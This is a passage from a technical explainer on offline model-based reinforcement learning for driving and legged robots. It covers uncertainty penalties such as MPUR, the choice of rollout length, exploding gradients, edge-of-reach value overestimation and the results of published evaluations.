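*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) takes an intermediate approach. For each state and action, its method predicts the future return with each model in an ensemble, keeps the k lowest predictions, and averages them with more weight on the lowest. Suppose three models predict returns of 10, 8 and 2, and k is 2. The plain average of all three is about 6.7 and the worst case is 2. The method gives a value between 2 and 5, depending on how heavily it weights the lowest prediction.

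This penalises only disagreement that affects the outcome. If the models predict different positions for a distant car but the same future cost, the policy receives no penalty, whereas MPUR would penalise it for the variance in pixels. Lin and colleagues used fixed settings across their benchmarks, which reduces the need for tuning. Their result is a guaranteed lower limit on the true return only if the real dynamics are among the sampled models, which a builder working from traffic footage cannot check.

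## Choosing how many steps to look ahead

The rollout length T sets how many steps of an action's consequences are included in training. If T is too small, the rollout ends before slow-starting drift becomes apparent. If T is too large, the later costs come from predictions that no longer resemble real traffic, and the gradient becomes too unstable to use.

T is easier to think about in seconds. *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving* (Sobal, Canziani and colleagues, 2022) uses steps of 0.1 seconds on the same Interstate 80 recordings, so 20 steps cover two seconds. Canziani points out in *Prediction and Policy learning Under Uncertainty (PPUU)* that a car at 100 km/h travels roughly 30 metres in one second, so a 20-step rollout at that speed covers about 60 metres of road.

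### How a later cost reaches an earlier action

Write s_i for the predicted state at step i of the rollout, a_i for the action that leads to it, and U_i for the uncertainty cost there. By the chain rule, the first action affects a later uncertainty cost through every state in between:

$$\frac{dU_i}{da_1}=\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial s_i}\;J_i\,J_{i-1}\cdots J_2\;\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial a_1},\qquad J_k=\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial s_{k-1}}+\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a_k}\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial s_{k-1}}$$

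Each factor J_k measures how much a small change in one predicted state changes the next. Its first term comes from the dynamics model, and its second from the policy, which chooses a different action in the changed state. The total gradient on a_1 is the sum of these expressions from i = 1 to T, so a larger T includes the first action's effects on more future steps.

For example, let x be the car's offset from the recorded path, and suppose that it grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step. Let U = x². The first action adds 0.1 to an offset of zero:

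| Step | Offset x | U | Contribution to the gradient on the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.023 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.051 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.114 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 0.506 | 0.256 | 5.13 |

The gradient on the action is 0.2 with T = 1 and about 9.1 with T = 5, roughly 45 times as large. The choice of T matters even more if the uncertainty cost ignores normal values, as MPUR's does. If U below 0.05 counts as normal, the cost first penalises the drift at step three, so training with T = 1 or T = 2 would do nothing to correct it.

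If the offset instead halves at each step, looking five steps ahead raises the gradient only from 0.2 to 0.27, so rollout length matters most where deviations grow.

A longer rollout also trains the policy to recover from its own errors. With T = 1, the policy acts only from recorded states, as in behaviour cloning, but from T = 2 onwards it also acts from states that its earlier actions produced. Suppose that from the second step it can steer back by k times the current offset, so that each step multiplies the offset by 1.5 − k. At k = 0, the gradient towards a larger k is zero for T = 1, 0.03 for T = 2 and about 2.0 for T = 5. Once k reaches 0.7, the factor is 0.8 and the offset shrinks towards zero.

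### The rollout-length experiment

Henaff and colleagues trained MPUR and MPER policies with different rollout lengths and tested them in replayed traffic. All the policies performed much better as the rollouts got longer. The researchers attribute this to longer rollouts keeping the policy's states close to the training data for longer. MPUR with z-dropout did better at most lengths than MPUR with the ordinary stochastic model or the deterministic model.

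Policies trained on the policy cost alone never reached the end of the road in the study's main comparison, even though it used the best rollout length for each method. Longer rollouts probably give these policies more opportunity to exploit the model's errors.

The experiment doesn't separate the two benefits of a longer rollout, which are gradients from later costs and practice acting from drifted states. A builder could separate them by running long rollouts but stopping the gradient from passing between steps. The policy would still act from drifted states, but each action would receive a gradient only from the cost at its own step. If performance stayed the same, the builder could drop the long chain of gradients and avoid the instability it causes.

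Later studies of other systems found mixed results on rollout length. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) also found that longer rollouts produced better policies for robot manipulation, within the range it tested. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, two methods that predict one step at a time performed clearly worse as rollouts grew from one step to five. The best T therefore depends on the model and the task, and a builder can't copy it from another system.

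### How prediction errors limit the length

Each prediction starts from the previous one, so the model's errors carry forward. Suppose that every step adds a new error of 0.01 metres and multiplies the existing error by a factor g:

| Factor g | Error after 5 steps | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 m | 0.09 m |
| 1.0 | 0.05 m | 0.20 m |
| 1.1 | 0.06 m | 0.57 m |
| 1.5 | 0.13 m | 66 m |

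The last row uses the growth factor from the example above, where looking ahead helped most. The model is still useful at five steps but worthless at 20. In unstable situations, it takes a long rollout to reveal a mistake, but the instability also makes long rollouts less accurate.

The dynamics model's training and structure affect how quickly it reaches that point. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* replayed recorded actions for 100 steps through several models of robot manipulation. From step 50, a model in the style of LeWorldModel began to deviate substantially in several recordings, and by step 100 its predictions were severely corrupted in all three recordings from one benchmark. A model trained on its own repeated predictions did better.

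*SuperMimic* (2026), which trains a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded motion, reports the same benefit. Its dynamics model trains on several steps of its own predictions and learns to correct its errors. The model remains stable when the policy then trains on 32-step rollouts, which are longer than any the model trained on. MPUR's dynamics model trained on 20-step rollouts, so anyone using a larger T with it should check its predictions beyond step 20.

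Layer normalisation is another way to stabilise long rollouts. It rescales the activity inside a network layer to a fixed overall size, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In a simulated running task, *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* reports that predicted states grew uncontrollably after about ten steps unless the model used layer normalisation. The method prevents absurdly large predictions, but the predictions can still be inaccurate.

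A model can also predict the result of several actions at once, so it feeds its own output back less often. With ten actions per prediction, for example, a 100-step rollout needs ten predictions instead of 100. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) uses such a model for rollouts of more than 100 steps. The policy has to commit to each group of actions in advance, which is risky in traffic because the driver ahead may brake in the meantime.

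Any single value of T is a compromise, because the model is more accurate in some states than in others. For this reason, *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) criticises the common practice of gradually lengthening all rollouts during training, and instead adapts each rollout's length to the model's uncertainty. Gradual lengthening makes most sense when new data keep improving the model. A fixed model trained on fixed recordings doesn't become more accurate as the policy trains.

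### Unstable gradients and computing time

Long rollouts can be hard to train on even with a perfect model. The gradient contains a product of up to T − 1 factors J_k, which tends to explode if most are above 1 and vanish if most are below 1. In the growing-offset example, the gradient on the first action is 9.1 at T = 5 but about 1.8 million at T = 20. More than half of it comes from the final step, where the model's predictions are least reliable. If the offset halves at each step instead, the contribution of step 20 is less than a trillionth.

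The study's published training script, *train_MPUR.py*, limits the size of the gradient before each update. This prevents a single huge change to the policy but doesn't change the gradient's direction, so the last few steps can still dominate. Sobal and colleagues consider short rollouts acceptable because, with vanishing and exploding gradients, costs far in the future would provide little usable gradient. They add that lane following mostly consists of short-term goals, such as keeping speed and distance.

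Using exact equations for the car's own motion, and the learned model only for the surrounding traffic, simplifies the calculation. In replayed traffic, this lowered the failure rate from 25.2% to 15.1%. Better gradients and more accurate predictions of the car's position may each explain part of the improvement.

*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) gives clearer evidence that optimisation is a separate problem. It uses gradients to plan action sequences and measures success inside the learned model, so prediction errors can't cause a failure. Over long horizons, the main difficulties were unstable optimisation and plans stuck in poor local optima.

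*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids repeated one-step predictions by using a policy that outputs several actions at once and a model that predicts all their results together. When the researchers kept this policy but used a model that predicts one step at a time, performance fell significantly, which they attribute to unstable gradients. Model accuracy still limits the horizon even in the full method, which got worse when they raised the horizon to five because its prediction error grew.

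Computing time is the simplest limit. *train_MPUR.py* compares ten dropout masks at each step, so a 20-step rollout needs 200 runs of the dynamics model for the uncertainty cost alone. Training must also keep intermediate results from every step in memory to compute the gradient. Computing time and memory use both grow in proportion to T, and the steps have to run in sequence because each takes the previous prediction as input.

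### The edge-of-reach problem

Many methods keep rollouts short and estimate the reward after the last step with a value function, a network that predicts the total reward from a given state and action onwards. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) describes this combination as a remedy for unstable gradients, and *SuperMimic* uses a value function after step 32. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) identified a new failure that the combination can introduce.

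A value function Q usually learns from its own later estimates. After an action a in state s leads to reward r and next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

$$r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

where π is the policy and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. This works if training eventually corrects the estimate at s′ too, which requires some rollout to continue from s′.

Short rollouts can prevent training from correcting wrong value estimates. Suppose that every rollout starts at position 0, lasts two steps and moves at most one position per step. The policy can reach position 2 only on the last step, so no rollout includes what happens after it. If the network gives position 2 a value of 50 and all real rewards are zero, training with γ = 0.99 raises the value of moving there from position 1 to 49.5, and the value of moving from position 0 to position 1 to about 49. The policy then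 learns to move to position 2, and further training never corrects the 50. In a neural network, raising the value at position 1 may also raise it at position 2, so the estimates can grow without limit.

Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. To test how much such states matter, they replaced the learned dynamics models with the true simulator and changed nothing else. The average score of MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, fell from 96.7 to 38.5 over nine datasets of simulated walking and running, whereas it should have risen if model errors were the only limitation. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty was zero everywhere. The same would happen to any method that relies on such a penalty.

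MOBILE's scores barely changed on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets but fell by more than 90% on all three Walker2d datasets. Model errors couldn't explain how large the value estimates became during training without a penalty. Rewards in the model would have had to be around 100 million to justify those estimates, but the rewards stayed below 10.

A small simulated task, in which the policy moved a point on a plane, gave more direct evidence. Training used 10-step rollouts, although the full task lasted 30 steps. It failed even with perfect dynamics, and the final policy headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. The policy succeeded when the researchers inserted correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which affected 0.4% of the states in training.

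The practical remedy, RAVL, trains several value functions and uses their lowest estimate of the value of s′ as the training target. The value functions tend to disagree at edge-of-reach states because training has not corrected them there, so the lowest estimate is cautious at the states that need it. RAVL averaged 93.8 with learned dynamics and 96.0 with the true simulator.

These results complicate the usual case for uncertainty penalties. Dynamics uncertainty tends to be high far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states are also common, so a penalty can succeed by keeping the policy away from states with bad value estimates. Sims and colleagues argue that this explains much of these penalties' success on standard benchmarks. They also say the learned models are highly accurate on those benchmarks, so model errors may matter more elsewhere. Traffic is much harder to predict than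 a simulated robot, so a builder who uses a value function for driving probably needs to guard against both model errors and bad value estimates.

Longer rollouts also reduce the dependence on the value function. Its estimate after H steps is weighted by γᴴ, which for γ = 0.99 is 0.95 at five steps, 0.37 at 100 and below 0.01 at 500. NEUBAY, the method without an uncertainty penalty, often uses rollouts of 64 to 512 steps for this reason. When a stricter limit on uncertainty shortened them, its average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the worst failures usually occurred because it severely overestimated future reward. In the maze tasks, the same change lowered the average only from 43.2 to 32.7.

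MPUR's objective is a plain sum of T predicted costs with no value function, so it doesn't have the edge-of-reach problem. But *train_MPUR.py* has an option to load a value function, and anyone who uses that option should check for overestimation.

Without a value function, the policy cost excludes everything after step T, so the policy can end a rollout just before an unavoidable crash without penalty. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres and five seconds, or 50 steps, to stop. MPUR's proximity cost partly makes up for a shorter rollout, because it covers a longer distance ahead at higher speeds and penalises the car for being too close before any collision occurs. Accounting for later collisions in the policy cost may be easier than making the dynamics model accurate for 50 steps.

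### How far ahead a model can rank policies

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines theoretically how far ahead a model can safely look. Training in a dynamics model requires it to rank policies correctly, even if the scores themselves are slightly wrong. Let J be a policy's expected total reward in the real environment and Ĵ its expected total reward in the model. In these symbols, a model is exploitable if there are two policies A and B with

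$$J(A)>J(B)\quad\text{and}\quad\hat J(B)>\hat J(A).$$

The paper proves that such a pair exists whenever the set of possible policies includes every small change to the action probabilities of at least one policy. The exceptions are when all the policies score the same, either in the model or in reality, and when the model ranks every pair correctly.

The proof compares how small changes to a policy affect the two scores. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers. Raising the first by one small unit raises the model's score by 1 and the real score by 0.9. Raising the second by one unit leaves the model's score unchanged but raises the real score by 0.4. Although the model is nearly right about the first number, raising it by one unit while lowering the second by three raises the model's score by 1 and changes the real score by 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, so the policies before and after this change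 form a reversed pair.

A reversal of this kind is possible unless the best direction of change is the same in the model and in reality for every policy, in which case the paper proves that the two rankings are identical. This result still holds if the set contains only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones, so choosing among good policies doesn't rule out a reversal.

A reversal may be too small to matter, though. The paper therefore defines a tolerance ε and counts a reversal only if the real environment prefers A by more than ε and the model prefers B by more than ε. It measures the model's error δ as the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted next states, over all states and actions. For example, if a driver really brakes with probability 0.30 and the model predicts 0.29, the distance is 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger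 than the tolerance is possible if

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

The left-hand side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter when γ discounts later rewards. With a tolerance of 1, the safe horizon simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error δ of 0.01 allows an effective horizon of 11, and an error of 0.001 allows about 33, so making the model ten times as accurate extends the horizon only about threefold.

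The formula follows from a limit on how far any single policy's predicted score can be from its real score. At a horizon of 11 and an error of 0.01, that limit is 1. Suppose A's real score is more than 1 above B's. For B's predicted score to be more than 1 above A's, the model's errors on the two policies would have to add up to more than 2, which is impossible.

The threefold gain depends on keeping the tolerance fixed while the total possible reward grows with the horizon. A tolerance of 1 is about 9% of the maximum reward at a horizon of 11, but only 3% at 33. If the tolerance is instead set at 10% of the maximum, the same limit allows a horizon of about 12 for an error of 0.01 and 112 for an error of 0.001. Builders therefore need to decide whether absolute or relative loss matters before using the formula.

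The effective horizon is not the same as T, because MPUR adds up T costs without discounting them. A similar calculation works for a fixed rollout. If each prediction has an error of at most δ, the real and simulated rollouts can stay identical up to step i with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. After they separate, a cost between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1 per step. The total difference is therefore at most

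$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\big(1-(1-\delta)^i\big).$$

For this to stay below 1, T can be at most 13 when δ = 0.01 and 44 when δ = 0.001.

Neither calculation gives a usable limit for driving, because the theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and total variation distance works badly for continuous positions. If a neighbouring car will certainly be at one position and the model predicts a position one millimetre away, the error makes no practical difference, but the two distributions have no outcome in common. The distance between them is therefore 1, its maximum, and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is only 2.

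The theorem also uses the model's worst error over all states and actions, including swerves that no driver ever made, and recordings can't show how large that error is. The theorem doesn't account for an uncertainty penalty that keeps the policy away from such actions. Even in small examples, the limit can be very cautious. For the paper's four pairs of models, at an effective horizon of 10, the largest actual reversals were 0, 0, 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula could rule out only reversals above 7.83, 5.58, 8.79 and 8.52. The theorem mainly helps a builder see how accuracy and rollout length trade off, but choosing T requires measurements.

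### A procedure for choosing T

1. **Find the shortest useful rollout.** List the mistakes that matter and estimate how long each takes to become visible in the costs. A car at 30 metres per second that points one degree away from its lane moves sideways at about 0.5 metres per second. With one metre of room, it reaches the lane marking after about 19 steps of 0.1 seconds. A rollout of five steps would probably miss this mistake unless the uncertainty cost detects it earlier.

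2. **Find the longest reliable rollout.** Run the dynamics model on held-out recordings with the drivers' recorded actions, and measure its error separately at each step. Compare it with a simple prediction, such as every car keeping its current speed and lane. T should stop before the model loses its advantage, or before its uncertainty stops indicating which predictions are wrong. Policies will also visit less familiar states than the recorded drivers did, so this estimate is probably optimistic.

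3. **Check the gradients.** For several starting states, measure how strongly the cost at each step affects the first action, and repeat this with different draws of the latent variable. Steps whose contributions are close to zero add computing time and little else. If the last few steps dominate and their direction changes with every draw, T is too large for training by gradient descent, even if the predictions are still accurate.

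4. **Train policies at several lengths.** Values such as 5, 10, 20 and 40 cover a wide range, as long as they lie within the limits from the earlier steps. *train_MPUR.py* estimates the normal level of uncertainty for the chosen rollout length before training starts, and a builder should repeat this whenever T changes. The penalty weight may need adjusting too, because a longer rollout includes more of the steps where uncertainty is high.

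5. **Compare the policies outside the model they trained in.** For driving, this means replayed traffic on the validation trajectories, with several training runs at each length. The training totals are not comparable, since a longer rollout adds up more costs. If performance stops improving beyond the variation between runs, the shortest length that reaches that level is the best choice, because it takes less computing time and relies on fewer uncertain predictions.

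Sometimes the dynamics model's predictions become unreliable before the rollout is long enough to be useful. A sensible first remedy is to train the model on longer sequences of its own predictions, because this leaves the policy's objective unchanged. If that isn't enough, the builder can make the policy cost respond earlier to danger or add a value function with protection against overestimation.

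## Testing whether the penalty worked

The most direct test of the uncertainty penalty is to train one policy with it and one without it, keep everything else the same, and run both outside the dynamics model. Henaff and colleagues compared MPUR with value gradients, an existing method that trains the policy through the model on the policy cost alone:

| Training | Predicted policy cost | Uncertainty cost | Average distance | Reached the end of the road |
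|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 0.05 | 1081.2 | 14.9 m | 0.0% |
| With the penalty | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 m | 73.5% |

Inside the model, the policy without the penalty had less than half the predicted cost of the policy with it. In the test, the policy without the penalty hit another car or left the road after about 15 metres on average.

Low predicted cost combined with high uncertainty indicates that the policy is exploiting the model, getting its low cost in states where the recordings don't support the model's predictions. Neither is enough evidence alone, because a skilled driver would also have a low predicted cost and an unfamiliar manoeuvre can be safe. If the table uses MPUR's scaled uncertainty, uncertainty in these states averaged more than a thousand standard deviations above the normal level. At λ = 0.5, the unpenalised policy's total cost would be about 541, compared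 with 0.33 for the penalised one.

Only real outcomes can confirm that a policy is exploiting its model. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) formalises this exploitation as an overestimate of the policy's return. *Dream-MPC* measured the gap between predicted and actual return over ten test episodes for each of three random seeds. The driving comparison reports costs in the model but distances in the test, so it doesn't give this gap. Applying the policy cost to the states the car reaches in the test as well would provide it.

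The two rows of the table may differ in more than the penalty. The unpenalised policy used the deterministic dynamics model, but the paper doesn't specify which model the penalised policy used. The main results show whether the penalty itself worked, because they compare matched penalised and unpenalised policies for each kind of model.

### Results on the recorded motorway

Each test car starts at the beginning of the road segment at its recorded speed, and the policy then controls it until it reaches the end, collides or leaves the road. The test trajectories played no part in training the dynamics model or the policies. Henaff and colleagues trained each method with three random seeds:

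| Method | Dynamics model | Average distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drivers | none | 209.4 m | 100% |
| No action (constant speed and direction) | none | 87.3 m | 16.2% |
| One-step imitation (behaviour cloning) | none | 73.8 ± 7.9 m | 7.3 ± 4.1% |
| Policy cost only | stochastic | 17.1 ± 4.3 m | 0.0% |
| Policy cost only | deterministic | 11.9 ± 4.2 m | 0.0% |
| MPUR | stochastic with z-dropout | 171.2 ± 4.5 m | 74.8 ± 3.0% |
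| MPUR | stochastic | 166.8 ± 2.4 m | 71.8 ± 1.0% |
| MPUR | deterministic | 162.4 ± 2.8 m | 69.1 ± 1.6% |
| MPER | stochastic | 70.0 ± 8.0 m | 4.6 ± 2.1% |
| MPER | deterministic | 157.4 ± 0.7 m | 63.7 ± 0.5% |

Adding the penalty raised the success rate from 0 to 69.1% with the deterministic model and from 0 to 71.8% with the stochastic one. The test set is a sample of about 560 cars, which gives a success rate near 75% a standard error of roughly 2 percentage points. The variation between seeds doesn't include this sampling error, because the policies from every seed are tested on the same cars. The sampling error is far too small to explain the penalty's effect, but it is a reason to be cautious about the differences between the three versions of MPUR.

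Doing nothing succeeded 16.2% of the time, compared with 7.3% for one-step imitation. A car on a motorway already points along its lane at a reasonable speed, so leaving the controls alone works until the traffic ahead changes. The one-step imitation policy often veered into other lanes, as covariate shift would predict. Without the do-nothing baseline, readers might mistake its 7.3% success rate for evidence of some driving skill. The policies trained on the policy cost alone did much worse than doing nothing, so their actions were harmful.

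MPER uses no hand-written policy cost, and with the deterministic model it came within about 5 points of the matching MPUR policy. It failed with the stochastic model, probably because of the latents inferred from the recorded future.

The averages also give a rough idea of when failures happen. If successful cars drive about as far as the human average, MPUR's failed cars must have averaged only about 58 metres, slightly less than the 64 metres for failed cars under the do-nothing policy. Many of MPUR's failures therefore came early in the drive. Those cases are worth checking one by one, because some cars may start in gaps that the test makes very hard to survive.

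### Replayed and interactive traffic

In the test environment, every other car follows its recorded path and ignores the car under test. Henaff and colleagues chose this design because a realistic test needs other drivers who react as humans do, and simulating them requires a policy that drives like a human, which is what the researchers are trying to produce. They also rejected hand-written rules for the other cars because such rules probably wouldn't reproduce the variety of human driving.

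Replay can count a sensible action as a failure because the other cars keep to their recorded paths and speeds. If the policy brakes gently where the recorded driver kept going, the car behind drives into it, where a real driver would have slowed down. The human drivers' 100% success isn't a fair comparison for the same reason, since the recorded traffic had reacted to the exact path the human took and doesn't react to the policy's.

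Sobal and colleagues measured how much this matters. They kept the replay test and added an interactive one, in which learned policies drive all the other cars and can respond to the car under test. They compared two trained policies with two planners that use no trained policy. The first policy is the MPUR-style one, and the second is trained the same way except that exact equations predict the car's own motion. At every time step, each planner improves a sequence of future actions by gradient descent, carries out the first action and plans again. One planner uses a traffic model that responds to the car's motion, and the other treats traffic as independent of it.

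| Controller | Failures in replay | Failures among cars using exact motion equations | Failures among MPUR-style cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPUR-style policy | 25.2 ± 3.0% | 9.5 ± 1.0% | 5.7 ± 2.6% |
| Policy with exact motion equations | 15.1 ± 1.9% | 1.0 ± 0.1% | 1.1 ± 0.3% |
| Planner, responsive traffic model | 25.4 ± 1.4% | 4.2 ± 1.1% | 3.3 ± 0.9% |
| Planner, independent traffic model | 13.2 ± 1.2% | 1.5 ± 0.5% | 1.7 ± 0.6% |

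The MPUR-style policy failed much less often when the other cars could react, which suggests that replay exaggerates its failure rate. But the 5.7% to 9.5% range doesn't estimate its failure rate among human drivers, because the other cars use policies from the same family. They may be unusually predictable to the car under test, and they don't reproduce careless or aggressive driving.

The choice of test also changes which controller looks best. The planner with the independent traffic model had the fewest failures in replay, while the policy with exact motion equations had the fewest in interactive traffic. Sobal and colleagues point out that replay favours the planner because the planner assumes that other cars never react, which is true in replay.

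In a further comparison, interactive testing showed an improvement that replay did not. MPUR's original policy cost is the same for driving off the road as for crossing a lane marking. Sobal and colleagues added a separate cost for leaving the road and retrained the MPUR-style policy. Its replay failure rate hardly changed (25.2% before and 25.4% after), but its interactive failure rate fell from 7.3% to 2.1% with one kind of traffic and from 4.8% to 3.3% with the other. The interactive rates before the change were somewhat lower than the 9.5% and 5.7% for the same method in the main comparison, which gives an idea of how much such results vary.

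The policy with exact motion equations also had this off-road cost, so the equations themselves account for the fall from 25.4% to 15.1% in replay. In interactive traffic, they account only for the falls from 2.1% to 1.0% and from 3.3% to 1.1%.

Sobal and colleagues also designed an emergency by hand, in which the car under test is driving between two others and the one in front suddenly brakes. Only the planner with the independent traffic model avoided a crash. They suggest that assuming independence is reasonable here, since the braking car won't react to the car behind. They also suggest that a trained policy becomes a smooth function that rarely outputs extreme actions, while a planner can brake as hard as the situation requires. An uncertainty penalty could make the policy even less likely to brake hard if hard braking is rare in the recordings, but the experiment doesn't separate these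 causes. It also covers only one scenario, which is enough to expose a weakness but not to estimate a failure rate.

The planners took about 510 milliseconds per simulation step with the independent traffic model and 1,163 with the responsive one, while a trained policy took 1.2 milliseconds. Each step covers 100 milliseconds of driving, so the planners were about 5 and 12 times too slow, respectively, for real time on the researchers' hardware.

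Speed is also why the planner with the responsive traffic model omits the uncertainty cost, which made each round of gradient descent impractically slow. That planner uses 11 rounds over 20 predicted steps, or 220 runs of the traffic model for every action. Using ten dropout masks at each predicted step would add 2,200 more. Training a policy requires the same extra computation, but only once, before the car drives.

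The planner with the independent traffic model had no uncertainty cost either, and adding one would have had little effect. Its traffic predictions and their uncertainty don't depend on the planned actions, so the cost's gradient with respect to those actions would be zero. The planner also has few ways to exploit the model, because no action can make a neighbouring car disappear from the predictions, and exact equations govern the controlled car's motion. The penalty is less necessary when a builder can separate the known part of a system from the learned part in this way.

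Policies with similar success rates can drive very differently. Sobal and colleagues ran three MPUR-style policies, identical except for the random seed, on the same 1,000 recorded situations. With actions scaled to an overall standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation between the policies' actions in the same situation averaged 1.04. Policies from the same training procedure thus disagreed about as much in one situation as actions varied across all situations. Testing one policy is therefore fairly little help in predicting how another from the same procedure will drive.

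### Other ablations and poorer data

Chang and colleagues tested MILO, which imitates an expert inside a penalised dynamics model, on five simulated bodies: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant, and a humanoid. For each body, they had a million transitions from a policy that scored between 25% and 66% of the expert's performance. They added very few expert examples, such as 100 state-action pairs for the humanoid. They sampled these at random from many runs because behaviour cloning can succeed on these tasks with one complete expert run.

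MILO beat behaviour cloning on all five bodies, whether the cloned policy learned from the expert data alone or from both datasets. Cloning both datasets worked better than cloning the expert data alone, but it still copied mediocre actions along with good ones. MILO came close to the expert on three of the bodies. On the other two, Walker2d and the humanoid, it reached expert performance once it had as many expert examples as one full run contains.

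To isolate the penalty's effect, Chang and colleagues set it to zero and trained again. On Hopper and Walker2d, learning was less stable without it and generally ended at a lower score. The penalty also helped in the driving study, where its effect was much larger. Without the penalty, MILO still compares the policy's states and actions with the expert's and includes a behaviour-cloning loss, both of which discourage the policy from straying. MPUR has neither, so the penalty is its only protection.

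*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* tests the penalty separately from a hard stop that ends uncertain rollouts. On medium-quality data for three simulated bodies, performance dropped significantly without the penalty, even with the hard stop in place. The penalty without the hard stop also failed far from the data, where the ensemble's variance may not match the true error. The NEUBAY experiments in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* favour omitting the penalty, but they used settings tuned without it. Removing the penalty from a method tuned with it is likely to bias the comparison in the opposite direction, so a fair test tunes each version separately.

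The penalty can't supply missing data, and MILO's results show how suddenly performance can fall when coverage gets worse. Chang and colleagues collected two further datasets for each body, one from a policy about half as good as the original and one from a random policy. The scores are fractions of the expert's performance, averaged over five seeds:

| Body | Original data | Policy half as good | Random policy |
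|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.33 | 0.42 ± 0.36 |
| Walker2d | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.27 ± 0.06 | 0.23 ± 0.12 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| Ant | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.21 ± 0.52 |
| Humanoid | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 0.08 ± 0.01 |

The HalfCheetah score fell from 0.96 to 0.01 when the data came from a weaker policy, while the Ant score barely changed. Tested only on the original data, the two would have looked about equally reliable. MILO's theorem depends on how well the data cover the expert's states, and the quality of the policy that collected the data is only a rough proxy for that coverage. The weaker policy probably never reached the states the expert usually visits in HalfCheetah, but did in Ant.

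Poorer data also made some results less repeatable. On Hopper, the variation between random seeds rose from 0.01 to 0.33, so a single training run on the poorer data could produce a policy that works well or one that hardly works.

### Walking robots

Tests on simulated bodies and replayed traffic don't show whether the method works on a physical machine. In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) applied it to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. Their dynamics model has five output networks on a shared base. At every predicted step, training subtracts λ times the disagreement between these networks from the reward. The policy has to follow commands for walking speed and turning rate.

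They first trained policies with different penalty weights (λ) and tested them outside the dynamics model. At λ = 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model, but in the test the robot collided with things or failed to walk. At λ = 2 or above, it stood still or made small, useless movements. At λ = 1, the reward in the model rose steadily and the robot walked well. The usable range was narrow, since halving or doubling the best weight made the policy fail.

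They then compared penalised and unpenalised training on three simulated robots: an arm that reaches for targets, a humanoid and ANYmal D. Each robot had four datasets, collected from random policies, half-trained policies, fully trained policies and a mixture of training stages. The penalised method did best overall, with the clearest advantage in walking, where unpenalised policies fell or collided. The arm needed the penalty less when the data covered its movements well. Small errors probably matter less in reaching because the arm can correct them at the next step, whereas they can make a walking robot fall.

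For the hardware test, the robot collected its own data by walking inside a virtual boundary under randomly chosen speed commands. When no safe command was found, a fallback command sent it back towards the centre. About an hour of walking gave 180,000 transitions. A policy trained on recordings from the robot, without a physics simulator, then made the real robot walk.

This is important evidence that the approach can work outside simulation, but it doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. *Offline Robotic World Model* presents the hardware result only as a video, without a success rate or a comparison with an unpenalised policy. According to its appendix, the penalty and real data alone weren't enough for fully stable training, partly because the real recordings lacked labels for when the feet touched the ground. Adding simulated data with those labels made training more stable, but it required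 a simulator again. According to Zymla and colleagues, a later version of the work reports that a policy trained this way can outperform the policy that collected its data.

Zymla and colleagues repeated the experiment on penalty weights with their own dynamics model of ANYmal D and about six million simulated transitions. As they raised the penalty weight λ from zero, the policy visited states where the model was less uncertain and earned less reward in the model. The gap between its reward in the model and its reward in the simulator also narrowed.

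A narrower gap between imagined and actual rewards means less exploitation, but not necessarily a better policy. A robot that stands still is easy to predict, so its gap is close to zero. Suppose one policy scores 10 in the model and 8 in the simulator, and another scores 2 in both. The second has no gap, but the first walks better. The gap is therefore useful for detecting exploitation but unsuitable for choosing λ.

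The study was mainly about cutting off uncertain rollouts while training the dynamics model. With an ensemble, this matched the accuracy of fixed 32-step rollouts using 72% fewer rollout steps. The error in predictions 160 steps ahead also fell, from 0.429 to 0.389. But policies trained in this model did not walk clearly better than those trained in the fixed-rollout model.

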